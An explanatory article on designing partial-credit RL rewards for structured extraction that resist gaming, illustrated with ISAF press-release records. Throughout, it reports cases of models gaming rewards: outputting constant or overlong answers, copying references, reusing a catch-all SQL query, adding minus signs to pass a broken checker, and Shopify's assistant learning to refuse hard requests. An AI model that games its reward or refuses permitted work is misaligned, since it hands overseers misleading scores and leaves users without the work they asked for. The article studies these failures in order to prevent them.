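# Designing partial credit rewards for structured outputs that resist gaming

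## What partial credit is and how it trains a model

Partial credit is a reward for an answer that is partly right. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the program gives no credit for partly correct answers, the model may have almost nothing to learn from, but if it gives some, training may drive the model towards answers that get the credit without doing the task. Researchers call this gaming, or reward hacking. The reward rises while the model does the task no better, or does it worse.

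The problem mostly concerns structured outputs, which are answers that software can separate into parts: a record of fields, a list, a tree, a set of boxes on an image, a computer program. Scoring one usually requires a reference answer, the stored correct answer for that input (often called "gold"). The reward is the number the scoring program assigns to the output, and the training algorithm receives no other information about the output's quality. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) sorts rewards into three families: checks by tools such as compilers and test suites, comparisons with a reference, and scores from a learned model. Partial credit for records and lists comes from comparison with a reference, while partial credit for programs comes mostly from tool checks.

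### Scoring one record

Strick van Linschoten (2026), in *My first RL environment*, wrote a small scoring program for press releases from ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. The model reads a release about a military operation and extracts five fields: the province, the type of event, the group that the operation targeted, the minimum number of people killed and the minimum number captured. (The counts are minimums because the releases often mention "several" or "multiple" insurgents and give no figure.) An earlier post in the same series, *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026), gives a partly right record next to its reference answer:

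| Field | Reference answer | Model's output | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Province | Helmand | Helmand | yes |
| Event type | airstrike | airstrike | yes |
| Target group | Taliban | Haqqani | no |
| Minimum killed | 2 | 1 | no |
| Minimum captured | 0 | 0 | yes |

The program first tries to read the output as a record in JSON, a standard text format for data. If that fails, the reward is 0. Designers call such a condition a gate. If the output passes, the program converts each value to lower case, strips stray spaces, counts the fields that match the reference and divides by five. Here, three of the five fields match, so the reward is 0.60.

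This fraction-of-fields rule is about as simple as partial credit gets, but it contains several decisions a designer might want to revisit. Reporting one death when there were two loses as much credit as reporting fifty. The province and the number captured carry equal weight. A model that answers in prose, "I think this was a detention near Kabul", gets 0 even if both facts are correct, because the gate comes first.

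The rule also treats the reference as always correct. In another of Strick van Linschoten's examples, the model wrote "paktia" for the province, the reference had the rarer spelling "paktya", and an otherwise perfect record scored 0.80. The rarer spelling appears in 197 of the collection's 4,822 items. On those items a model scores higher by reproducing it, because the reward measures only agreement with the reference.

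### Scoring a list

Lists have to be scored differently, since a model can report too many items as well as too few. Suppose the record also has a field for the districts where the operation took place. The reference lists four districts: Marja, Nad Ali, Sangin and Garmser. The model reports three, of which two are correct: Marja, Nad Ali and Kajaki. There are five common ways to score this answer.

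- Exact match is 1 if the two lists contain the same items and 0 otherwise. Here it is 0.
- Precision is the share of reported items that are right: 2/3, or about 0.67.
- Recall is the share of correct items that the model reported: 2/4, or 0.50.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / (0.67 + 0.50), or about 0.57.
- The Jaccard score is the number of items in both lists divided by the number of items in either. The lists share two items and contain five different ones between them, so it is 2/5, or 0.40.

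Precision and recall are each easy to satisfy alone. A model that reports only Marja has a precision of 1, and a model that lists every district in the country has a recall of 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so the Marja-only answer scores 0.40 instead of the 0.63 an ordinary average would give. The Jaccard score is stricter. It equals F1 / (2 − F1), so it ranks any set of answers to one question in the same order as F1 but spaces them differently.

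### From a score to a change in the model

A reward does nothing until a training algorithm uses it. One widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), where "policy" means the model seen as a rule that turns an input into a distribution over possible outputs. GRPO takes one input, say one press release, and samples a group of outputs for it, which practitioners call rollouts. *DAPO* (2025), a report on an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses groups of 16. The scoring program gives each output a reward. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

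$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here *G* is the size of the group, *r*ᵢ is the reward of output *i*, and *A*ᵢ is its advantage. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

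If four records in a group score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The algorithm makes the first record more likely and the last one less likely, and the two middle ones have no effect. The effect of a score depends on the other scores in the group. If every other record had scored 0.2, a record scoring 0.6 would have been the best answer and the model would have moved towards it. Because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, a very small difference in credit can also produce a large update.

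GRPO limits how much one update can change the probability of any token (a word or piece of a word). As *DAPO* explains, under the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one update. A habit therefore has to earn reward across many groups before it becomes established.

The model also learns from negative advantages. Strick van Linschoten compares reinforcement learning with two simpler ways of using the same scores. One trains the model to imitate only the outputs that score above some threshold, and the other trains it on every output, weighted by reward. With weighting, an answer in prose gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from it, whereas under GRPO the same answer falls below the group's average (unless the whole group fails) and the model becomes less likely to produce it.

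*GRPO without the maths* (2026), another post in the same series, points out that GRPO grades each attempt as a whole. This is especially awkward for structured outputs, because every token in the record that scored 0.8 gets the same push, including the tokens of the one wrong field. The effect should cancel out over many groups, since records with that field right will score higher on average, but within a single group the algorithm does not separate the part that earned the credit from the rest.

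Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older alternative to group comparison, trains a second model, called a critic, to predict how well an attempt will go, and compares the result with that prediction. *GRPO without the maths* quotes the developer z.ai, which moved from group comparison to PPO for its model GLM-5.2 because attempts at long tasks split into varying numbers of pieces with very different lengths. Extracting a record from a press release is a short task, so group comparison works well enough.

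### Why designers want partial credit

An all-or-nothing reward gives 1 for a fully correct output and 0 for any other. None of the same four records is perfect, so all of them get 0. The mean and every advantage are then 0, and the model learns nothing from the group. The record with four correct fields gets the same reward as gibberish would. *ReCast* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, calls this "near-miss collapse".

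Groups in which every response earns zero are common on hard tasks. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) reports that 83% of the responses sampled during training on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, earned zero. If those failures were spread evenly over the problems, about 47% (0.83⁴) of groups of four would be all zeros. The true share would be higher because failures cluster on the harder problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a 14-billion-parameter model training on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from software repositories. Nearly every group was all zeros. When the run stopped at step 146, only about 5% of outputs passed any test, and the model had become no better at fixing bugs.

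The general arithmetic is simple. If each output succeeds independently with probability *p*, a group of *n* contains at least one success and one failure with probability

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

At a success rate of 1%, a group of 8 is informative about 8% of the time and a group of 64 about 47% of the time. Updates from groups that contain a success are also erratic. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) shows that a single success among *n* outputs receives an advantage of √(*n* − 1), while each failure receives −1/√(*n* − 1). In a group of 16, the success receives +3.9 and each failure −0.26, so one lucky output dominates the update.

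How much a task needs partial credit therefore depends on how good the model already is at it. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained video-generating models on puzzles and tried a reward for complete success only. This worked on mazes, which the starting model could already solve fairly often. It gave little useful signal on Sokoban and FlowFree, where the starting success rate was close to zero. On those puzzles, credit for intermediate properties of a solution gave the model something to learn from before full successes became common.

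The evidence is less direct for short text answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared exact match with token F1, which scores the overlap between the words of an answer and those of the reference answer. Training on exact match alone did worse, and the proposed explanation is again that most groups were all zeros. The experimenters ruled out unstable training as the cause, but they could not test the proposed explanation directly because they did not log how much the rewards varied within each group. Among completed attempts that used two searches, the exact-match model answered best (0.386, against 0.378 for the F1 model), but this comparison is hard to interpret because the fraction of attempts completed differed between rewards.

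Empty groups can also be addressed without partial credit. *DAPO* keeps sampling and discards every group in which all outputs succeed or all fail. Adding this step to a system that already had several other improvements raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. *Explore More, Drift Less* favours larger groups, and argues that with enough exploration, rewarding only the final outcome can suffice even on long interactive tasks. Both approaches have the advantage of leaving the definition of success unchanged, but they require more sampling, and neither helps much if the model practically never succeeds. Partial credit instead extracts a signal from outputs that have already been generated.

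Partial credit is an obvious choice for information extraction because a long extracted record is usually partly correct. *ProUIE* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model to extract entities, relations and events. Its reward combines coverage of the broad categories, F1 on the details and a penalty for mismatches. *Extract-0* (2025) used GRPO for document extraction, and the mean reward rose from 0.488 to a peak of 0.661.

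### Why partial credit is risky

*Extract-0* describes that rise as a 35.4% enhancement in extraction quality. The figure is a little generous, since the average reward settled at around 0.58 to 0.59, roughly 20% above the start. The bigger issue is that the curve measures reward, not quality. Better extraction is the most natural explanation for the rise, but the curve can't establish it, because it would look the same if the model had found an easier way to raise its score.

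GRPO makes any output that scored above its group's average more likely, whatever the reason for the score. A model could ignore the text and write "detention", "Taliban" and 0 killed for every press release. Whenever those three values happen to be right, it scores at least 0.60, which matches the Helmand record in the table, even though that record seems to have taken its province and airstrike from the text. An all-or-nothing reward would almost never give this constant answer any credit, but with partial credit it may well be among the best in its group early in training, when real attempts to extract the values are still poor.

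Models trained for real products have gamed rewards in subtler ways. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* quotes the e-commerce company Shopify on training its assistant Sidekick. When asked to select customers whose account status was "enabled", the model learned to search the free-form customer tags for that word instead of checking the status field. The resulting filter was well formed and contained the right word, but it selected customers by the wrong property.

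Partial credit can also reward an honest attempt that is not close to correct. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared all-or-nothing rewards with rewards for the share of tests passed, and found that partial credit did not reliably produce models that were better at programming by the end of training. A fundamentally wrong approach can pass more tests than a sound one with a small bug. So a designer who adds partial credit has to check both that a higher score means the output is closer to correct and that the score is hard to fake.

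The problem is much older than language models. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that invented its own rules of thumb and rated their worth. One rule, H59, rose almost to the maximum rating of 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture. The rules could modify the program's code, including any safeguard in it, so Lenat eventually moved part of the code to a protected level that the rules could not change.

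## Listing the cheap strategies a reward must not pay for

A designer can find many of a reward's weaknesses before training by writing some worthless outputs by hand and running the existing scoring program on them. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) did this with ComtradeBench, a test in which a model downloads trade records page by page, removes duplicates and submits a clean set. An empty file with tidy metadata scored 0.648 out of 1. A file of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct file. The scorer compared the number of submitted lines with the number declared in the submission, and never compared the records with the true ones. As a result, it deducted 0.398 when correct records came with a contradictory description but did not penalize invented records.

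ComtradeBench evaluates models after training, so the harm was a misleading leaderboard. If the same scorer were used as a training reward, it would not reward real records more than invented ones.

### Six strategies to price first

The table shows six low-effort strategies applied to the press releases, each with a lenient, deliberately crude rule that would reward it.

| Strategy | What the model does | Lenient rule | Reward |
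|---|---|---|---|
| Constant record | Gives the commonest value for every field | Share of matching fields | 0.54 on average (worked out below) |
| Empty output | Lists no districts | Full marks if the list contains no errors | 1.00 |
| Listing everything | Names all of Afghanistan's roughly 400 districts | Recall | 1.00 |
| Repeating a correct item | Writes "Marja" four times when the reference has four districts | F1, with each repeat counted as a new match | 1.00 |
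| Copying the input | Pastes the whole release into the province field | Credit if the field contains the reference value | 1.00 if the release names the province |
| Well-formed but wrong | Invents a plausible record | 0.3 for valid JSON, 0.7 for the fields | At least 0.30 |

Published work describes less obvious versions of these rules. τ-bench tests customer-service agents by checking the final state of a database and, on some tasks, looking for required text in the reply. On some tasks the database should not change, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that outputs all the data it can find passes 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. Refusing is a wordier form of the empty output. *Reward design for RL, grounded in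 a structured-extraction task* reports that Shopify's Sidekick learned during training to explain why it couldn't help instead of attempting difficult requests.

Long lists are probably the most natural exploit for a structured output. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name the emotions in a recording. The metric ignored synonyms, so extra words barely lowered the score, and each one was another chance of a match. The model produced long strings of emotion words until its designers added a length penalty.

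In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to draw boxes around objects in images, using mean average precision (mAP), a standard object detection score, as the reward. The official scoring tool ignores any category missing from an image's reference answer, so it does not penalize a box labeled "dog" on an image with no dog. The model learned to report every category named in the prompt and drew many duplicate boxes. After training, its score on a test using all 80 categories fell from 14.2 to 11.8. When the researchers scaled down the reward for every surplus box, the trained model scored 21.1.

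A model can copy its way to a reward only when it has access to a correct answer. *Kevin* (2025) gave models a slow but correct reference implementation and trained them to write fast code for graphics processors. Smaller models often just copied or called the reference. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) planted the correct answer in mathematics prompts, disguised as a problem number. The trained model copied it, and failed when the experimenters swapped in a wrong number.

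Rewards for good form are harder to avoid because designers often have a good reason for them. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a reward that gives a program 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on tests. The stages address a real problem, since many of the model's programs crashed or printed nothing. But a one-line program that prints "hello" gets 0.6, while a program that passes half the tests gets only 0.8.

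### What the constant record earns

Anyone with the reference answers can price the constant record by counting how often each field takes its commonest value. Suppose (these rates are invented) that the commonest province is right in 20% of records, the commonest event type in 60%, the commonest target group in 70%, the commonest number killed in 80% and the commonest number captured in 40%. A model that always writes those five values earns on average

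$$\frac{0.20 + 0.60 + 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.40}{5} = 0.54$$

An all-or-nothing reward would give the same model about 0.03, if the fields vary independently.

Subtracting 0.54 from every reward, so that the constant record averages zero, doesn't help, because every output loses the same amount and the ranking stays the same. GRPO already subtracts the group's mean. The four records that scored 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 would now score 0.26, 0.06, 0.06 and −0.14, but their advantages would still be +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Rescaling so that a perfect record scores 1 again makes no difference either, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the change. The subtraction only helps a person reading the training curve see how far the model is above a blind guess.

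Changing the weights does help. If each field counts in proportion to one minus its rate, the weights are 0.8, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, which add up to 2.3. The constant record then earns

$$\frac{0.8(0.20) + 0.4(0.60) + 0.3(0.70) + 0.2(0.80) + 0.6(0.40)}{2.3} \approx 0.44$$

A model that reads the releases badly and gets each field right half the time earns 0.50 under either set of weights. With equal weights the constant record earns 0.54, so training would favour a model that outputs it without reading the releases. The new weights reduce the constant record's score to 0.44, which is lower than the bad reader's.

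The margin is small. The new weights also give the province 35% of the reward and the number killed only 9%, which is a strange choice if the user mainly wants to count deaths. In that case, the designer might keep the weights the user wants and instead balance the training data so that fewer releases have the most common values.

Fields with few possible values cause a related problem even when the model varies its guesses. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO gives a lucky guess the same large advantage as a correct answer reached by reasoning, which pushes the model towards guessing. The paper's remedy changes how the size of the advantage is calculated, without changing the reward. It matched GRPO on mathematics problems with open answers and did better on problems with a small set of possible answers.

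### Four tests

Hand-written strategies cover only the exploits that somebody thought of. Four tests rule out broader classes of exploits. In these tests, *r*(*y*) is the reward for output *y* on a given input.

1. Only correct outputs reach the maximum: if *r*(*y*) is the highest possible reward, *y* is correct.
2. Adding a wrong item never raises the reward: if *y*′ is *y* plus an item that is not in the reference answer, then *r*(*y*′) ≤ *r*(*y*).
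3. Correcting an error always raises the reward: if *y*′ is *y* with one wrong part put right, then *r*(*y*′) > *r*(*y*).
4. No blind policy comes near what an honest, mediocre attempt earns. Averaged over the training inputs, the best policy that ignores the input earns clearly less than a model that reads the input and often gets it wrong.

The last test is looser than the others because the designer has to choose the mediocre attempt and the margin. The starting model's own output is a sensible choice for the attempt, since the blind policy competes with it early in training.

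*Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues, 2022) studies formal counterparts of three of these tests for classifiers and proves which common measures satisfy them. Precision and recall both fail the requirement that only a correct answer gets full marks, since the Marja-only list has perfect precision and the list of every district has perfect recall.

Token F1 fails the wrong-item test. The reference list (Marja, Nad Ali, Sangin and Garmser) contains five words. An answer of "Marja" matches one of them and scores 0.33. If the model adds Ali Abad, a district at the other end of the country, the word "Ali" matches too and the score rises to 0.50. Recall passes, but only because the test allows a wrong item to leave the reward unchanged. A model rewarded on recall can therefore add guesses to its list without penalty and gain from any that happen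 to be right. If the model can easily produce long lists, the designer should require a wrong item to lower the reward.

Exact match fails the correction test because a record with four correct fields earns 0, the same as a record with three. Some statistical measures also fail it, though less obviously. Gösgens and colleagues show that with more than two classes, fixing an error can lower Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for chance agreement.

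Accuracy, F1 and the Jaccard score all fail a version of the blind-policy test called constant baseline, which requires random predictions to get the same average score however often they predict each class. F1 fails because random guessing scores higher when it includes more items. If the reference contains a share *p* of all possible items, listing everything has precision *p* and recall 1, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). With 4 correct districts out of 400, that is about 0.02, which is harmless, but with 3 correct labels out of 6 it is about 0.67. Whether F1 is safe against listing everything depends mostly on how many possible items there are.

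Kappa has a constant baseline, but it is awkward to use as a reward. Estimating chance agreement requires many predictions, and a single field of a single record provides only one. The formal definition also excludes predictions that put every item in the same class, which is what a constant record does in every field. The designer still has to do the calculation in the previous section.

Gösgens and colleagues prove that a measure with a constant baseline cannot be a mathematical distance, even after rescaling. A distance is useful when the reference answers contain mistakes, because the score against a slightly wrong reference stays close to the score against the truth. The Jaccard score has this property but lacks a constant baseline, so it rewards blind guessing.

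The four tests also conflict in practice. The share-of-fields reward rises with every corrected field, so it must also give credit for fields that a blind guess gets right. An all-or-nothing reward gives blind guesses almost no credit, but it doesn't rise until the last error is corrected. I don't expect any partial-credit rule to avoid this conflict entirely, though the weights above show that a designer can reduce its effects.

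### A gamed optimum and a trap

A reward has a gamed optimum when the highest-scoring output is not the desired one. ComtradeBench's scorer is an example, because it gives invented records as much credit as real ones. More training cannot fix this, and a more capable optimiser will find the wrong output sooner.

In a trap, by contrast, the correct output still scores highest, but a low-effort output scores well enough that training settles on it. Kulkarni and Srikumar (2025), in *Reinforcing Code Generation*, ran into what looks like a trap while training models to answer questions with database queries. A query that failed to run lost 100 points. One that ran received 1 point, plus up to 100 for overlap with the correct result, plus a bonus of 1,000 for an exact match. Asked for the city where an athlete had won the most medals, the model CodeGemma wrote a query that returned everything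 about all her medals. It reused the query for other athletes, changing only the name, and received 101 points.

A correct query would have scored 1,101, so the correct answer still had the highest reward. The large bonus, meant to steer the model strongly toward correct answers, had less effect than its size suggests because the experimenters sampled only two queries per question. With two different rewards, GRPO's advantages are always +1 and −1, whatever the gap. A query that scored 101 against one that scored 1 was therefore reinforced as strongly as a query that scored 1,101 against one that scored 101. After training, the share of CodeGemma's queries that failed to run fell from 11.1% to 4.5%, but the share that were exactly correct barely changed, from 49.5% to 49.7%. Another model, SQLCoder, did not develop the habit under the same reward and improved from 31.5% to 49.8%.

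*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can get trapped on a shortcut. In the paper's simplest setting, training raises an output's log-odds weight at a rate equal to its current probability times its advantage over the average reward. Suppose a shortcut output earns 0.54 and has a probability of 20%, the correct output earns 1 and has a probability of 0.1%, and everything else earns 0. The average reward is then 0.109. The shortcut's weight grows at 0.20 × 0.431, or about 0.086, and the correct output's at 0.001 × 0.891, or about 0.0009, so the shortcut's weight grows almost a hundred times faster even though it earns about half as much. As the shortcut's probability approaches 1, the average reward approaches 0.54 and the updates shrink towards zero, much as they do in a GRPO group whose outputs all earn the same reward.

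Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long if the correct output starts out rare enough. The proof assumes a much simpler model than a neural network, with a single input and outputs that share no features. The mediocre output need not block progress when it resembles the correct one. With partial credit, a half-right record is plausibly a step towards a correct one if the model got it by reading the text, but not if the model gives the same record for every input.

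They also tested the idea on a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint, and the other gave 1 only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. On some unequal pairs, however, partial credit succeeded and all-or-nothing failed, so unequal difficulty suggests a risk with partial credit but doesn't prove it will fail.

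The starting model matters for the same reason. *Kevin* attributes its copying problem to the weakness of the smaller models. When no honest attempt worked, the copied code was likely to be the only output in the group with a positive reward. A stronger model reduced the problem, but it still optimised the trivial operations and left the compute-heavy ones to the existing library until the designers gave zero reward to any answer that called the library's functions.

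### Skalse's theorem

Could a designer avoid all this by finding a reward that is impossible to game? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the question a precise form. Take a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, and a proxy, which training uses. Let *J*₁(π) and *J*₂(π) be the average true reward and the average proxy reward of a policy π. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ in the set under consideration such that

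$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

Their main result covers all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose their outputs at random. Over these policies, a proxy reward is hackable unless it ranks them all exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards has the same average for every policy.

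A pair of rewards can be hackable even when both rank single answers identically, as F1 and the Jaccard score do. The three-district answer from earlier scored 0.57 on F1 and 0.40 on Jaccard. A policy that gives the perfect list half the time and a completely wrong one otherwise averages 0.50 on both. Switching from that policy to always giving the three-district answer raises the average F1 and lowers the average Jaccard score, so the pair is hackable, though few people would call the switch cheating.

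A policy's average reward is a linear function of how often it does each thing. If policies are plotted by these frequencies, those with equal reward lie on parallel planes. When the planes for two rewards are tilted differently, they cross, and there are always policies near the crossing that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. Changing the credit for a half-right answer, relative to a right and a wrong one, is enough to change the tilt.

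Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds if we consider only policies whose proxy reward is close to the best achievable, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. The argument about tilted sheets still applies because both sets have volume, meaning that each contains some policy together with every small variation on it.

A finite set of policies has no volume, and for any true reward and almost any such set, some unhackable proxy is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on one line, a condition missing from the original statement. If they do, two rewards must rank the policies in the same order or in opposite orders, unless at least one reward is constant.

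The theorem guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, so the designer's proxy may still be hackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that either cleans a room or doesn't. If the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts clean rooms is unhackable. If the last room is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the first two rooms (worth 2.5) gives a higher count than cleaning the last one alone. Counting correct fields has the same weakness whenever one field is worth more to the user than two others together.

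The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts any reversal between any two policies, no matter how unlikely they are to arise in training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than a base policy. If we treat test scores as the true reward and the untrained model as the base policy, the object detector whose score fell from 14.2 to 11.8 was hacking its reward, but CodeGemma, whose accuracy stayed about level, was not. This definition is closer to ordinary usage, but it can miss a trap that wastes training without making the model worse.

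### What "cannot be gamed" can mean

The score a low-effort strategy can earn shows how exposed a reward is to gaming, but it does not predict whether a model will learn that strategy. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a model whose reward gave 3 points for writing at least three lines of reasoning, which the model could have earned by padding. The model wrote six lines on average. Correct answers had more lines than incorrect ones (6.5 against 5.5), and a larger share of those lines contained arithmetic. This is evidence against simple padding, though not against subtler exploits, and a different model or a longer run might have produced a different result.

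A designer can therefore defend a claim about how specific strategies score, but not a claim that a partial-credit reward is impossible to game. Here, the defensible claim is that no strategy on the list averages more than 0.44 on this data, while the starting model averages 0.50. This claim also depends on two conditions that none of the four tests can check.

Testing a reward on canned outputs assumes that the reference answers are correct and that the scoring program does what its designer intended. If the reference contains "paktya", a reward can pass every test and still teach the model that rarer spelling. Wang, Joshi and colleagues deliberately broke a mathematics checker so that it accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer, and their model learned to reason as usual and put a minus sign in front of the result. Testing only the intended rule on paper would not have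 revealed this flaw, so the designer has to run the canned outputs through the actual program. Someone also has to watch for new strategies during training, because the list is never complete.

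## Scoring a single text, number or date

A program that counts matching fields needs a rule for what counts as a match. A strict rule rejects correct values written in an unexpected way, while a lenient one gives credit to outputs that only resemble the right value or that include it among many wrong ones.

The table shows how eight rules score two outputs for the province field when the reference is "Helmand". One output is "Helmand province", a legitimate variation, and the other lists all 34 Afghan provinces. Each province name counts as one word, and an edit means inserting, deleting or replacing one character.

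| Rule | Score | "Helmand province" | All 34 provinces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if the two are equal after normalisation | 0 | 0 |
| Alias table | 1 if both map to the same standard name | 1, if the table has this variant | 0 |
| Output contains reference | 1 if it does | 1 | 1 |
| Reference contains output | 1 if it does | 0 | 0 |
| Word recall | Shared words / words in the reference | 1 | 1 |
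| Word F1 | 2 × shared words / (words in the output + words in the reference) | 0.67 | 2/35, or 0.06 |
| Edit similarity | 1 − edits / length of the longer text | 0.44 | about 0.03 |
| Word Jaccard | Shared words / different words in either | 0.50 | 1/34, or 0.03 |

Word recall and the first kind of substring credit give full marks to both the honest variation and the list. Only the alias table separates the two completely.

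### Exact match and alias tables

Exact match compares two texts after normalisation, which removes differences that shouldn't matter, such as capital letters. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025), a paper on training search agents, gives a common form of the rule:

$$R(a, \mathcal{A}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \operatorname{norm}(a) = \operatorname{norm}(a^*) \text{ for some } a^* \in \mathcal{A} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

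Here *a* is the output and 𝒜 is the set of accepted answers. A model that doesn't work out the answer can earn reward only through a lucky guess, such as naming the most common province.

Normalisation can cause a scorer to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, found that "56,000" got no credit against "56000", although their program removes punctuation. The most likely explanation is that it replaces the comma with a space, which leaves two words, "56" and "000". Deleting punctuation outright can give wrong answers credit, because "1.5" becomes "15" and minus signs disappear.

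The larger problem with exact match is that it rejects correct answers. *Beyond Exact Match* (2026) audited models that extract product attributes, such as colour or material, and found that 23.2% of the exact-match failures were correct in meaning. Benchmarks for this task often store one standard value per attribute, so any other way of writing it counts as an error.

In the press releases, 197 items have the rarer spelling "paktya" in their reference. Suppose a model writes four records for one of these items, all right in every field, three with the usual spelling "paktia" and one with "paktya". Exact match gives the first three 0.8 and the last one 1, so their advantages under GRPO are −0.58 each and +1.73. Training then pushes the model towards the rarer spelling as hard as it would towards the only correct answer in a group of four.

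An alias table fixes this without making the rule more lenient. The one in *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* takes a few lines of code. It maps "paktya" to "paktia", "nimroz" to "nimruz" and "dai kundi" to "daikundi", and the program applies it to both the output and the reference before comparing them. All four records now score 1. Any wrong province still scores 0, as does the list of 34, because the table accepts only the spellings entered in it.

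The post takes its list of valid provinces from an outside source, because the reference column also contains regions such as "southern afghanistan" and cells with several values. It suggests a second reward for naming any real province. If a designer added this reward to the total, a model could earn it by writing "Kandahar" every time. The check is safer as a gate that withholds credit when the output matches a faulty reference that isn't a province.

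A matching rule can't make up for a wrong reference answer, so some designers remove items that have one. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained models to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools. They dropped 57 of 1,623 training questions, mostly because the tools query live databases that no longer return the stored values. Wan and colleagues used a language model to screen their questions and reference answers, and discarded 62% of the original training set as wrong, ambiguous or badly formed.

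### Substrings, word recall and word F1

Some designers avoid alias tables by accepting any output that contains the reference. This handles "in Helmand" and "Helmand province" with one line of code. It also gives full marks to an output that copies the whole press release, and it is unsuitable for numbers, since an answer of "13" would match a reference of "3".

*R1-Searcher* (2025) compared this rule, under the name "cover exact match", with exact match and F1 as rewards for a search agent. The agent trained with cover exact match often wrote long answers that contained the right one along with irrelevant information. *ZeroSearch* (2025) attributes the same problem to exact match. But exact match usually gives no credit to an answer with extra words, so the reward in *ZeroSearch* may in practice have checked only whether the output contained the answer.

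The reverse rule accepts any output that the reference contains. It allows for short forms, such as "Kandahar" when the reference is "Kandahar City", but a model can game it with a very short output. The letter "a" appears in 30 of the 34 province names, and most programming languages treat the empty string as part of every string, so a blank field would earn full marks.

Word recall is a graded version of the first rule. It accepts the reference's words in any order and gives partial credit for part of a name, but it doesn't penalize extra words. Dariani and colleagues found that a recall reward for tool calls led their model to make 18.33 calls per question, while the reference solutions averaged 3.15. In 97% of attempts, the model used up its budget without answering. Rewards based on F1 reduced the number of calls to about three per question.

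F1 discourages long lists because every extra word lowers precision. The list of 34 provinces shares one word with the reference, and together they contain 35 words, so the list's F1 is 2/35. When a question has several accepted answers, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* uses the highest F1 among them, so F1 can be combined with a list of aliases.

Short lists of guesses are harder to penalize. If the correct answer is "Helmand", then "Helmand Kandahar" earns 0.67, the same as "Helmand province". The formula counts one surplus word in each and doesn't distinguish a harmless word from a second guess, so F1 can still reward a model for hedging.

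F1 is particularly bad at scoring dates. Wan and colleagues found that "June 3, 1943" scored 0.67 against "2 June 1943", and a birthday that was off by two years scored the same. Much of the credit goes to the parts that are easiest to guess. If the reference is "20 February 2011", "21 February 2011" earns 0.67 but "February 2011" earns 0.80. A model with less than a 40% chance of getting the day right will score higher on average by leaving it out.

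Word order doesn't affect the score either. On one mathematics question, the wrong answer ℤ₂ (the integers modulo 2) scored a perfect 1.00 against 2ℤ (the even integers), because the two expressions break into the same pieces.

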